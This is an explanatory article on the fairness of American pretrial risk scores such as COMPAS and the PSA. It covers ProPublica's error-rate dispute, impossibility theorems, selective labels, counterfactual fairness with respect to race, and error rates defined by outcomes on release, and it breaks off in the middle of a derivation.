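# Counterfactual fairness and counterfactual error rates in criminal risk scores

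## Pretrial risk scores and the missing outcomes of detained people

A pretrial risk score is a number or category, computed from a person's record, that estimates the chance of a new arrest or a missed court date while the person awaits trial. Judges in many parts of the United States see these scores when they decide whom to release and whom to hold in jail. Since 2016, journalists, statisticians and lawyers have argued over whether the scores treat Black and white defendants fairly. Most of the evidence compares scores with recorded outcomes, but the records don't show what detained people would have done if released. Some researchers therefore define a score's errors by what a person would have done if released. Others ask whether a person's score would have changed had the person been of another race.

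### From arrest to release or detention

The steps vary by state and county. The Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026) describes California's. Police take an arrested person to the county jail for booking, where the sheriff may release the person immediately in exchange for a signed promise to appear in court. Someone who does not qualify can post bail, money or property that secures their return. A county schedule lists the amount. Most people who post bail buy a bond from a commercial company for about 10 percent of that amount, and they generally lose this money even if prosecutors never file charges. Everyone else waits in jail for arraignment, the first court appearance, which state law generally requires within 48 hours, excluding Sundays and holidays.

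At arraignment a judge can release the person on their own recognizance, meaning without payment, and can add conditions such as GPS tracking or regular check-ins. The judge can also set bail or order detention. These are different decisions, but people who cannot afford their bail often stay in jail until the case ends. Elsewhere the first decision may involve no hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied four Utah counties where a judge made that decision from a paper file.

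The court may consider the risk that the person will miss a court date, known as failure to appear, and the risk that they will commit a new crime. Detention nearly eliminates both risks while it lasts, but it seriously harms someone who is legally innocent. The Judicial Council of California cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, who found that pretrial detention raised the likelihood of conviction by 13 percent. Most of the increase came from guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped.

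### How COMPAS and the PSA work

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of the company Northpointe. According to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, COMPAS scores derive from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe keeps the exact calculation secret. Race is not an input, according to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), though other inputs may correlate with it. Each pretrial defendant receives separate scores for reoffending, for violence and for failure to appear. All three run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

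The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is open and much simpler. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development, and its designers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County’s Public Safety Assessment*. The tool needs no interview. Its nine inputs, listed in APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, are:

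- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest
- any prior misdemeanour conviction
- any prior felony conviction
- prior violent convictions
- failures to appear in the past two years
- failures to appear before that
- any prior sentence to incarceration

Each factor adds points, and the number of points depends on the outcome being predicted. Four of the factors count towards a score for failure to appear, and seven count towards a score for new arrest. Age, for example, counts towards the new-arrest score but not the failure-to-appear score. Both totals are converted to a scale from 1 to 6. A third calculation, for violent arrest, produces a yes-or-no flag.

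Each jurisdiction turns these scores into a recommendation using its own Release Conditions Matrix. APPR's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* describes this as a grid that matches the two scaled scores to a level of release, with a table of conditions for each level. Two counties can therefore make different recommendations for the same scores. Imai and colleagues report that the judge in Utah saw the scores, the nine input values, the past events behind them and the local recommendation, and could depart from that recommendation.

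### The dispute over COMPAS

Suppose a court flags everyone who scores above some cut-off as high risk. Let S=1 if a person is flagged and S=0 if not. Let Y=1 if the bad outcome appears in the record and Y=0 if it does not, and let A be the person's group, here race. The false positive rate, P(S=1 | Y=0), is the share of people with no recorded bad outcome who are flagged. The false negative rate, P(S=0 | Y=1), is the share of people with a recorded bad outcome who are not flagged. The score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group.

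ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these quantities for Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS mainly for pretrial release. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial cases, and searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a flag.

| Measure | What it counts | Black defendants | White defendants |
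|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Reoffenders among all defendants | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | Reoffenders among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Calibration | Reoffenders at each score from 1 to 10 | Similar to white defendants | Similar to Black defendants |

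ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The score had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest. Northpointe answered that a flag meant much the same thing in both groups because the positive predictive values were close, and other critics showed that the scores were calibrated. A later reanalysis, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a data error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent but barely changed the two error rates. The disparity remained when ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, leaving out medium ones, and Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

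Each side had computed figures that matter to a different person. A judge who sees a score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely they are to be flagged as high risk, and ProPublica defended its analysis from that defendant's position.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sets of figures in the COMPAS dispute constrain each other. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for its two error rates. Out of everyone in the group, the share who are flagged and do not reoffend is (1−p) × FPR. The share who are flagged and do reoffend is p × (1−FNR). The ratio of the first share to the second must equal (1−PPV)/PPV, because both describe the make-up of the flagged group. Rearranging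 gives

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, at least one of the error rates must differ between them. With the COMPAS base rates, a score with a PPV of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent in both groups would have a false positive rate of about 46 percent for Black defendants and 28 percent for white defendants. Changing the cut-off can't remove the imbalance as long as PPV stays equal.

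Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that are probabilities. The theorem concerns three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across the two groups for people who do not. All three can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

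A short calculation explains why. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its base rate p. If reoffenders have an average score of y and everyone else has an average score of x, then p·y + (1−p)·x = p. When x and y are the same in both groups, two different values of p can satisfy this equation only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

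Unequal error rates alone therefore don't prove that someone built a score badly, but they still have consequences for the people flagged. Chouldechova showed that when flagged people receive a longer penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white non-reoffenders equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures, a rule that added ten days in jail for a flag would give Black non-reoffenders about two more days, on average, than white non-reoffenders.

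Both theorems are arithmetic, and they hold for whatever outcome one puts into them. The outcome in the COMPAS dispute was the recorded one.

### What court records leave out

People in jail have almost no opportunity to miss a court date, since guards bring them to court, and little opportunity to commit a crime outside. Steging and Zbiegień (2026) examined 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*. Where a judge had denied bail, 0.01 percent of the cases ended in a failure to appear, typically because of an escape or a death. Attendance was nearly perfect because the defendants were in jail, so it doesn't show how reliably they would have come to court if released.

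Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe the problem. D=1 means that the court detains a person, and D=0 means that it releases them. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y0 if released and Y1 if detained. The recorded outcome Y equals Y0 for released people and Y1 for detained people, so at most one of the two can be observed. Y0 matters more to the judge, who needs to know it before choosing D, but it is never observed for detained people.

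In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) explain what this means for building a risk score. Their data came from a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate, but the reasoning also applies to bail. A model fitted to all recorded outcomes estimates P(Y=1), the chance of a bad outcome under the decisions courts made in the past, but a judge needs P(Y0=1), the chance of a bad outcome if the defendant is released.

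The risk estimated from recorded outcomes can differ greatly from the risk on release. Suppose 100 people have identical records, 40 of them would commit a new offence if released, and a court detains half of the 100 at random. The data will contain about 20 new offences, so the fitted model will estimate the risk at 20 percent when the risk on release is 40 percent. Measures of error are distorted too. If the score flags all 100 people, about 80 will be counted as false positives, although only 60 would not have offended if released. A score that correctly estimated the risk at 40 percent would look badly calibrated on these data.

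Pretrial data have selective labels, meaning that the outcome is available only for people who received one of the decisions, in this case release. Imai and colleagues trace the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and co-authors. Studying only released people works well in the coin-toss example, because the released half resembles the detained half. But judges tend to detain people who seem dangerous to them, sometimes for reasons that never enter a dataset, such as the details of a police affidavit. Where those reasons are sound, released people are safer than detained people with the same recorded features, and a model fitted to the released group will understate the risk of the detained group.

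Other repairs also rest on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. Steging and Zbiegień compared five of these repairs. Keeping the recorded outcomes assumes that every detained person would have come to court, while relabelling all detained people as failures assumes that none would have. The choice of repair sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of machine-learning model did.

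How much outcome data is missing depends on the follow-up period. ProPublica followed defendants for two years, and they spent an average of 623 days out of custody, so many people the court had detained before trial later had some chance to reoffend. The PSA's outcomes all fall between arrest and the end of the case, so the outcome on release is missing entirely for anyone held throughout that time. To estimate an error rate defined by what people would do if released, researchers have to fill in that outcome using an assumption or some special feature of the data.

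### Use and validation rules in 2026

Risk scores are now routine in many American courts. According to Imai and colleagues, dozens of jurisdictions give judges the PSA. *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, an undated survey, counted 11 entire states and 178 additional counties that relied on one of four widely shared tools: COMPAS, the PSA, and tools from Virginia and Ohio. The Judicial Council of California reports that all 58 of the state's trial courts use a tool. Thirty-seven counties have the PSA or are moving to it, and pretrial agencies produced 191,381 assessment reports in the year to June 2025.

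State laws on testing these tools vary. Illinois requires that its statewide tool not discriminate by race, gender, education, socioeconomic status or neighbourhood, and New Jersey bars discriminatory release recommendations. Nguyen and colleagues searched for such provisions and judged section 1320.35 of the California Penal Code the most detailed on fairness of the state laws they found on pretrial tools. The section, whose text appears in the California Legislature's *California 2019 SB36 Chaptered* (2019), requires agencies to validate a tool at least once every three years, with recent local data where they exist, and to publish the scoring rules and validation studies. Validation must measure how accurately the tool assesses the risks of failure to appear and of new crime, and "any disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity. The section does not specify whether to judge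 bias by calibration or by equal error rates, so a tool could meet one standard and fail the other.

The statute's wording is more exact about the missing outcome. It refers to the risk of a new offence "if the person is released", which in the notation above concerns Y0 for everyone assessed. But the yearly figures it requires on court attendance and new charges cover only released people. The Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024), which reports these figures for the state's pilot counties, covers only released people whose cases had ended. In the year to June 2025, California recorded 521,564 bookings for new offences, about 118,000 of which did not lead to a release within that year.

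## Two counterfactual questions: another race or another decision

Suppose a court detains a Black man whose score is high. Would his score have been lower had he been white? Would he have reoffended had the judge released him? Researchers call both questions counterfactual because each concerns something that did not happen, and they have based measures of fairness on both. As Coston and colleagues point out, the two questions change different things. The first is about how his score would differ if his race were different. The second is about whether he would reoffend if the decision, D, were different but his race and history stayed the same.

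### Kusner's definition and its three steps

The term counterfactual fairness comes from work on the question about race. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined a prediction as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let X stand for the person's recorded features other than group, and let S(a′) be the score the person would have received in group a′. A score is counterfactually fair if

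P(S(a′)=s | X=x, A=a) = P(S(a)=s | X=x, A=a)

for every score s, every set of features x and every pair of groups a and a′. Both sides describe people in group a with features x. The definition therefore never compares a Black defendant with a white defendant who happens to have the same record. It compares the Black defendant with himself under a different history.

Working out that different history takes a causal model, which consists of the recorded variables, some unrecorded background factors U, and an equation for how each variable depends on the others. A very small model of a risk score has three arrows:

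race (A) → prior arrests (X) → score (S), with background factors (U) → prior arrests (X)

Suppose that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods adds two arrests to every Black defendant's record. With A=1 for Black defendants and A=0 for white defendants, X = U + 2A, where U is the number of arrests the person would have had under lighter policing. The score flags anyone with four or more prior arrests. For a Black man with five, the calculation goes as follows:

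1. Infer his background factors from his record. Since 5 = U + 2, his U is 3.
2. Change his group to A=0 and leave U at 3.
3. Recompute. He would have had three prior arrests, so the score would not have flagged him.

The score fails the test even though race is not one of its inputs. A score based on X − 2A would pass, because X − 2A equals U, which race does not affect. But computing X − 2A requires knowing the defendant's race, which neither COMPAS nor the PSA uses. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance, in which leaving race out of the formula makes an otherwise fair price unfair.

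They also proved that a score is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that race does not affect, directly or through other variables. Few entries in a criminal record meet this condition. An analyst willing to assume more can posit an unrecorded factor and estimate its probable values from the record, or write an exact equation for each feature, as above, and use what remains after subtracting the effect of race. Kusner and colleagues tried both on the records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and admission tests. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used all the data, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. It was 0.929 with a posited factor called "knowledge" and 0.918 with exact equations. These last two models were only modestly less accurate, but they were fair only if the assumed causes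 were correct.

### Why data cannot settle the model

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data, even from experiments, generally cannot confirm such equations. For example, suppose that half the people in each racial group have a prior arrest. In one model, U alone determines who has one. In another, the values of U that give a white person a prior arrest are the same ones that give a Black person none, and vice versa. Both models predict the same records, and both predict the same averages in a hypothetical experiment that assigned race at random. But changing a person's race would never change their record in the first model and always would in the second, so a score based on prior arrests is either fair to everyone or unfair to everyone, depending on the model. The second model is far-fetched, but researchers need background knowledge to rule it out.

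The assumptions matter more when the model is less obviously artificial. Kusner and colleagues fitted a model to 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014, in which officers arrested 12.1 percent of the white men and 19.8 percent of the Black Hispanic men. They modelled arrests, searches and the use of force as effects of race and one unrecorded factor, labelled "criminality", which they assumed to be unrelated to race, so any racial difference in arrests had to come from race itself. They offered the model as an illustration and did not claim a solid theoretical basis for it.

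### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Race and a score can be connected in several ways, and people may object to some of them more than others. Suppose the small diagram also had an arrow from race straight to the score, and a further factor, such as place of birth, that is linked to race through segregation and affects the score by some other route. Write S(1, X(0)) for the score a person would receive if the formula treated them as Black but their prior arrests were what they would have been had they been white. The gap in scores then has three parts:

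- **Direct effect:** P(S(1, X(0))=1 | A=a) − P(S(0)=1 | A=a). Race changes in the formula and prior arrests do not.
- **Indirect effect:** P(S(0, X(1))=1 | A=a) − P(S(0)=1 | A=a). Prior arrests change as they would with race, and race in the formula does not.
- **Spurious effect:** P(S(0)=1 | A=1) − P(S(0)=1 | A=0). Everyone's race has the same value, and the difference that remains comes from common causes of race and score.

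In the policing example, the whole effect is indirect. Whether an indirect effect is unfair depends on the path, so Kusner and colleagues offer a second version of their criterion, known as path-specific fairness, that forbids only effects along paths someone has judged unfair. Their example is a university where women apply more often to courses that reject more people. They regard the path from sex through choice of course as acceptable because applicants choose freely. For a bail score, someone would have to judge whether the path from race through policing to arrests is fair, which can't be determined from data alone.

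### Three effects in the COMPAS data

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimated these effects in ProPublica's data without assuming particular equations. They first ran a search algorithm that finds the causal diagrams compatible with the statistical patterns in the data, allowing for unrecorded common causes. They then used background knowledge to narrow the result to one diagram for each attribute, for example by excluding any arrow from a person's criminal record to their age.

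Next they sampled the unknown quantities. Each draw filled in the unrecorded factors and the equations in a way that fitted the records. This gave one complete causal model, from which they could compute all three effects. Because they had reduced every variable to two values, each unrecorded factor needed only a limited number of values to represent any possible model. For race, with four recorded variables, that number was 2⁴ + 1 = 17. They kept 4,000 draws and reported the range that held the middle 95 percent. Strict bounds would be wider because they would have to cover every model that fits the records.

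The table gives the summary results of Rho and colleagues, in percentage points. A high score here means one above 5.

| Change | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Raw gap in high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: from any other to Black | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Age: from under 30 to over 30 | 3.3 to 45.1 (for the reverse change) | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
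| Sex: from female to male | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The direct effect of age is measured for a change from older to younger, so the positive figures mean that being young raises the score. Elsewhere in the paper, Rho and colleagues estimate the direct effect of moving from under 30 to over 30 at between −23.5 and 0.1 points, a range that just includes zero. Their other intervals for age, and the one for the indirect effect of sex, also differ between the text and the summary. COMPAS probably does score younger people higher, but these estimates give little indication of how much higher, and those for sex do not show even the direction of the effect.

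The interval for race is narrow because the diagram has no arrow from race to the charge, to prior offences or to the score. It connects race to them only through unrecorded common causes, which Rho and colleagues allowed wherever the search did not rule them out. Under this diagram, changing race changes no one's score, so S(0) equals S for everyone. The spurious effect then reduces to P(S=1 | A=1) − P(S=1 | A=0), which is the raw gap. The interval of 23.5 to 27.7 points is therefore the observed difference in high scores, with sampling error.

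On the same diagram, COMPAS satisfies Kusner's criterion for race, but Rho and colleagues do not conclude that it is fair. They argue that a spurious effect in a score can still be unfair, because the formula may rely on a proxy for race, such as a postal code. They also warn that another search algorithm could have produced a somewhat different diagram. Their paper's opening example has an arrow from race to prior record, because judges may treat Black defendants more strictly. If the COMPAS diagram included that arrow, part of the 25 points could count as an indirect effect, and COMPAS could fail the criterion on the same data.

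### Hidden causes and time to rearrest

Unrecorded common causes can also spoil a score built to be counterfactually fair. Unstable housing may lead both to arrests and to missed court dates, and a model that treats the background factors behind those two features as unrelated will compute the wrong counterfactuals. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for working out how wrong they could be. The method builds a fair predictor assuming no hidden common causes, then lets the background factors be correlated up to a chosen limit and finds the largest average squared difference between people's actual and counterfactual predictions. Analysts can also start with an unacceptable difference and ask experts whether the correlation needed to produce it is plausible.

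Kilbertus and colleagues applied this to the law school records and to a 2014 survey of British National Health Service staff, but not to criminal justice data. Unfairness rose once they allowed a small correlation, then changed slowly over most of the range. Even at high correlations, it stayed below the figures for two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. The comparison is rough because, for the ordinary predictors, they measured the distance from the fair predictor's output rather than the change in a prediction under another race.

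Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, asked whether people in the same COMPAS score band would go just as long without a new arrest if their race were different, rather than whether their scores would change. In their diagram, they assume that race has no direct effect on reoffending once the score and a person's social circumstances are fixed. If circumstances had no effect on timing either, Black and white defendants in the same band should stay free of arrest at the same rate. A difference between the two groups would then show that circumstances matter beyond what the score captures.

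Han and colleagues found no significant difference in the medium and high bands. In the low band, the curves separated after about seven months, with new arrests coming sooner for Black defendants. Han and colleagues suggest unequal access to housing, work and social support as the reason, though the data include none of these. Heavier policing could produce the same pattern, because the outcome is arrest. The pattern could also arise because the low band combines scores of 1 through 4. If a larger share of the Black defendants in it scored 4 and a larger share of the white defendants scored 1, the curves would separate even if each score meant the same thing in both groups.

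### The dispute over race as a cause

Every calculation so far has changed the value of race and left the rest of the model in place. Some statisticians have long objected that nobody can change a person's race, and that something is not a cause if no experiment can change it. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, considers this the wrong objection. Researchers already get around the practical problem with audit studies, in which, for example, employers receive matched applications under names associated with different races.

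Kohler-Hausmann's own objection is about what race is. Most academics say they accept that racial categories came from slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law and have no basis in biology. If so, she argues, race shapes what a person's other characteristics mean, and no "otherwise identical" white person exists for the comparison. In a bail case, three prior arrests in a heavily policed Black neighbourhood don't mean the same thing as three in a quiet white suburb, although the file shows the same number. She concludes that identifying discrimination requires an account of what racial categories consist of and a moral theory of fair treatment, and that a causal effect cannot replace them.

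Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, turn this into an objection to causal diagrams. These diagrams rely on modularity, the assumption that one could alter the mechanism behind any one arrow and leave the others untouched. In their example, a diagram shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass. Modularity implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue while "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects, but attending Mass is part of what being Catholic means. They apply the same argument to the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s admitted 44 percent of male applicants to graduate school and 35 percent of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A causal analyst treats choice of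 department as an effect of sex and separates it from discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that part of what sex means socially is the expectation that mathematics is for men. If they are right, the effects of sex cannot be divided into direct and indirect ones.

In defense of causal models, Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which someone might be able to make separately even if nobody could make them all at once. Others, beginning with Greiner and Rubin in 2011, replace race with perceived race, which an experimenter can vary. Han and colleagues adopt this reading. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as discrimination in the legal sense. The perceived-race reply also has a weakness for risk scores, because COMPAS and the PSA do not use race, so a different perception on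 the day of the assessment would change little. The perception would have to differ at every earlier stop, arrest and charging decision that built up the record.

A more recent reply accepts that race is socially constructed. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, start from a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson and also because it is red. Both explanations are true because crimson is a way of being red. Race, on their account, is likewise a high-level description of many lower-level natural and social facts about a person. It causes an outcome if changing those facts changes the outcome, so the test does not require changing race while holding those facts fixed.

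The analyst must say which facts make up race and which are separate from it. Mossé and colleagues accept that this involves moral judgement and that different choices give different verdicts. For example, a score based on arrests responds to race itself if exposure to heavy policing is part of being Black in America, but the same score may show no effect of race if the analyst counts policing as separate and holds it fixed. Their reply makes the question about another race coherent, but it leaves the answer open until people agree on what race includes.

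### Prior records and withheld help

Coston and colleagues raise two objections, one of them technical, that would remain even with such an agreement. The safest way to satisfy Kusner's criterion is to drop every feature that race affects, which would remove prior history. Six of the PSA's nine inputs concern past convictions, missed court dates or incarceration. Subtracting the effect of race, as in X − 2A, keeps some of that information but requires the full set of causal equations. Coston and colleagues say nobody knows enough to write those equations for the settings they study.

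Their other objection is that the criterion can hurt the people it should protect. They describe a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents or teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. A prediction that treats her as if she had been a boy all along rates her as low risk, so she gets no tutor, even though she needs one because of discrimination. How far this applies to bail depends on what happens to defendants who are flagged as high risk. If the court offers them transport or reminders of court dates, a Black defendant with unstable housing could lose help in the same way. If the court jails them, a lower score helps him and the objection is much weaker, though the judge would still be relying on an estimate that describes someone with a different history.

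### What a judge can change

At a bail hearing, the defendant's race and history are already fixed, but the judge controls the decision D. This makes the question about another decision easier to study. Nobody observes the score a person would have received as a member of another race, whereas court records show Y0 for everyone who was released. Judges also differ in how often they release people, and a court can run an experiment on whether judges see a score. These differences and experiments provide evidence about what detained people would have done if released, and researchers can use it without agreeing on what race consists of.

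The question about release still allows comparisons by race, such as whether the score flags the same share of each racial group among people who would not reoffend if released. Equality on this measure is part of a condition called counterfactual equalised odds. The comparison takes everyone's history as given, so it cannot show whether discrimination produced that history. But the assumptions needed to estimate Y0 mostly concern how judges choose whom to release, and researchers can check some of them against judges' actual decisions. Enforcing a criterion based on either question can lead to policies that do worse on every goal than an available alternative.

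## Error rates defined by what would happen on release

The error rates in the COMPAS dispute compare a score's flag, S, with the recorded outcome, Y. To find out how well a score predicts what people do on release, researchers replace Y with Y0, the outcome a person would have if the court released them. Each measure from the dispute then has a counterfactual version:

- **Counterfactual false positive rate**, P(S=1 | Y0=0): the share flagged among people who would not reoffend if released.
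- **Counterfactual false negative rate**, P(S=0 | Y0=1): the share not flagged among people who would reoffend if released.
- **Counterfactual precision**, P(Y0=1 | S=1): the share of flagged people who would reoffend if released. Precision is another name for positive predictive value.
- **Counterfactual calibration**: the predicted risk matches the share who would reoffend if released. Of people with a predicted risk between 30 and 40 percent, for example, about 35 percent would do so.
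- **Counterfactual equalised odds**, S ⊥ A | Y0: both error rates are the same in every group. The symbol ⊥ means "is unrelated to", so among people with the same Y0, the flag is unrelated to group.

The two versions can differ only because of detained people, whose recorded outcome is Y1. A flagged man who is detained until his case ends and has no new arrest counts as a false positive on recorded outcomes, even if he would have reoffended on release.

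### How the definitions developed

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues had already stated part of this idea in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). Their condition, predictive equality, requires a rule to detain the same share of each racial group among defendants who would not commit a violent crime if released. It applies to detention decisions rather than flags and covers only false positives, but it is defined in terms of Y0.

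They tested it using recorded outcomes from ProPublica's Broward County data, keeping 3,377 defendants who either were arrested again for a violent crime within two years or spent at least two years outside a correctional facility without such an arrest. Among those with no violent arrest, a rule that detained the riskiest 30 percent of all defendants would have detained 31 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. These figures measure predictive equality only if the people in the data resemble those left out, including people who spent much of the period in custody.

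In 2020, Coston and colleagues made the framework explicit by defining each measure in terms of Y0, setting out assumptions for estimating it from records, and working out when equality on Y implies equality on Y0. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2021), Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova relaxed equalised odds so that a score passes if the gaps between groups stay within chosen limits, such as five percentage points.

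Calibration and equal error rates conflict for Y0 just as for Y, and Mishler and colleagues chose equal error rates because of what they imply for detention. Suppose judges rely on the flag and on other information that, among people with the same Y0, is unrelated to both race and the flag. Counterfactual equalised odds, unlike calibration, then guarantees that judges detain the same share of Black and white defendants who would not reoffend if released. In practice judges also see charges and police accounts, which may well differ by race, so Mishler and colleagues claim only that the disparity can be small if judges depend mainly on the score.

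### A gap created by past detention

Suppose group 1 and group 0 each contain 1,000 defendants, 400 of whom would be arrested again if released. In each group, the score flags 280 of those 400 and misses the other 120. It also flags 120 of the 600 who would not be arrested again. In both groups, the counterfactual false positive rate is therefore 120/600, or 20 percent, and the counterfactual false negative rate is 120/400, or 30 percent.

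Now suppose that detention prevents every new arrest. In each group, 400 people would reoffend if released, and judges detain half of them in group 1 and a quarter in group 0, regardless of the flag. In group 1, detention prevents new arrests of 200 people, 140 of them flagged. The number of people with no new arrest rises from 600 to 800, and the number of those who were flagged rises from 120 to 260. In group 0, the same calculation gives 700 people with no new arrest, 190 of them flagged.

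| Measure | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend if released | 40% | 40% |
| New arrest on record | 20% | 30% |
| Counterfactual false positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Observed false positive rate | 260/800 = 32.5% | 190/700 = 27.1% |
| Counterfactual false negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| Observed false negative rate | 60/200 = 30% | 90/300 = 30% |
| Counterfactual precision | 70% | 70% |
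| Observed precision | 140/400 = 35% | 210/400 = 52.5% |

Detaining some of the other 600 people would not alter these figures, because they have no new arrest either way.

The score works identically in both groups, yet an analyst using the recorded outcomes would find two signs of bias against group 1. Its members without a new arrest are more likely to have a flag, and its flagged members are less likely to have a new arrest. Both gaps come from the judges' earlier decisions. If d is the share of would-be reoffenders whom judges detain, the observed false positive rate in this example is

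(600 × 0.20 + 400d × 0.70) / (600 + 400d).

The score's apparent false alarm rate rises as judges more accurately pick out people who would reoffend, from 20 percent when judges detain none of these people to 40 percent when they detain them all.

A developer could close the observed gap in false positives by withdrawing about one in six of group 1's flags at random. Before this correction, both groups have a counterfactual false positive rate of 20 percent and a counterfactual false negative rate of 30 percent. The correction would make these rates unequal, lowering group 1's false positive rate to about 17 percent and raising its false negative rate to about 42 percent.

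### Leaving detained people out

Error rates can also be calculated from released people only. In the example, if judges release everyone who would not reoffend, this gives the correct false positive and false negative rates but the wrong precision. Group 1 then has 600 released people with no new arrest, of whom 120 were flagged, so the false positive rate is the correct 20 percent. But precision among released people is 54 percent in group 1 and 64 percent in group 0, while the counterfactual figure is 70 percent in both.

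The error rates are correct only because the judges ignored the flag. Suppose instead that judges also detain half of the 120 flagged people in group 1 who would not have reoffended, and none of the 480 without a flag. Of the 540 released people with no new arrest, 60 have a flag, so the false positive rate appears to be 11 percent. The calculation omits the 60 flagged people who were detained, and these are the score's most harmful mistakes because the flag helped put them in jail.

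Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied what happens when a developer equalises error rates on data of this kind. In their main example, a bank learns whether someone repays only if it approved the loan. If past lenders were stricter with one group, the members of that group who got loans were unusually likely to repay. A developer who equalises error rates among approved borrowers will then set too high a threshold for the group's other applicants. In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, this method always set a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group than the full data would have justified. Kallus and Zhou proved that, under certain conditions, the adjusted rule harms the same group that the earlier decisions harmed.

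### The balance condition

Coston and colleagues proved three theorems, on base rates, precision and equalised odds. In each, groups that are equal on the recorded outcome Y are also equal on Y0 if and only if a balance condition holds. The theorems compare true quantities rather than estimates, so they hold even if judges act on information missing from the data, but they require that judges released at least some people of each relevant kind.

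The condition for base rates is the simplest. For each outcome y and group a, it is

P(Y1=y, D=1) − P(Y1=y, D=1 | A=a) = P(Y0=y) × [P(D=1 | Y0=y) − P(D=1 | Y0=y, A=a)].

If detention prevents every new arrest, nobody has Y1=1, and for y=1 the left side is zero. The condition then requires that judges detained the same share of would-be reoffenders in every group. Suppose instead that 40 percent of one group would have reoffended if released and judges detained half of them, while 25 percent of another group would have reoffended and judges detained a fifth of them. Both groups then have a recorded rearrest rate of 20 percent, although their risk on release differs by 15 percentage points.

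For equalised odds, it helps to split the observed rate into a part from detained people and a part from released people. Fix an outcome y, and let O(a) = P(S=1 | Y=y, A=a) be the observed share flagged in group a. Let C(a) = P(S=1 | Y0=y, A=a) be its counterfactual version. With y=0, these are the two false positive rates. With y=1, each is one minus a false negative rate. Then

O(a) = J(a) + w(a) × C(a),

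where

- J(a) = P(S=1, D=1 | Y=y, A=a) is the share of people with recorded outcome y who were both flagged and detained
- w(a) = P(D=0 | S=1, Y0=y, A=a) × P(Y0=y | A=a) / P(Y=y | A=a) is the weight on the counterfactual rate.

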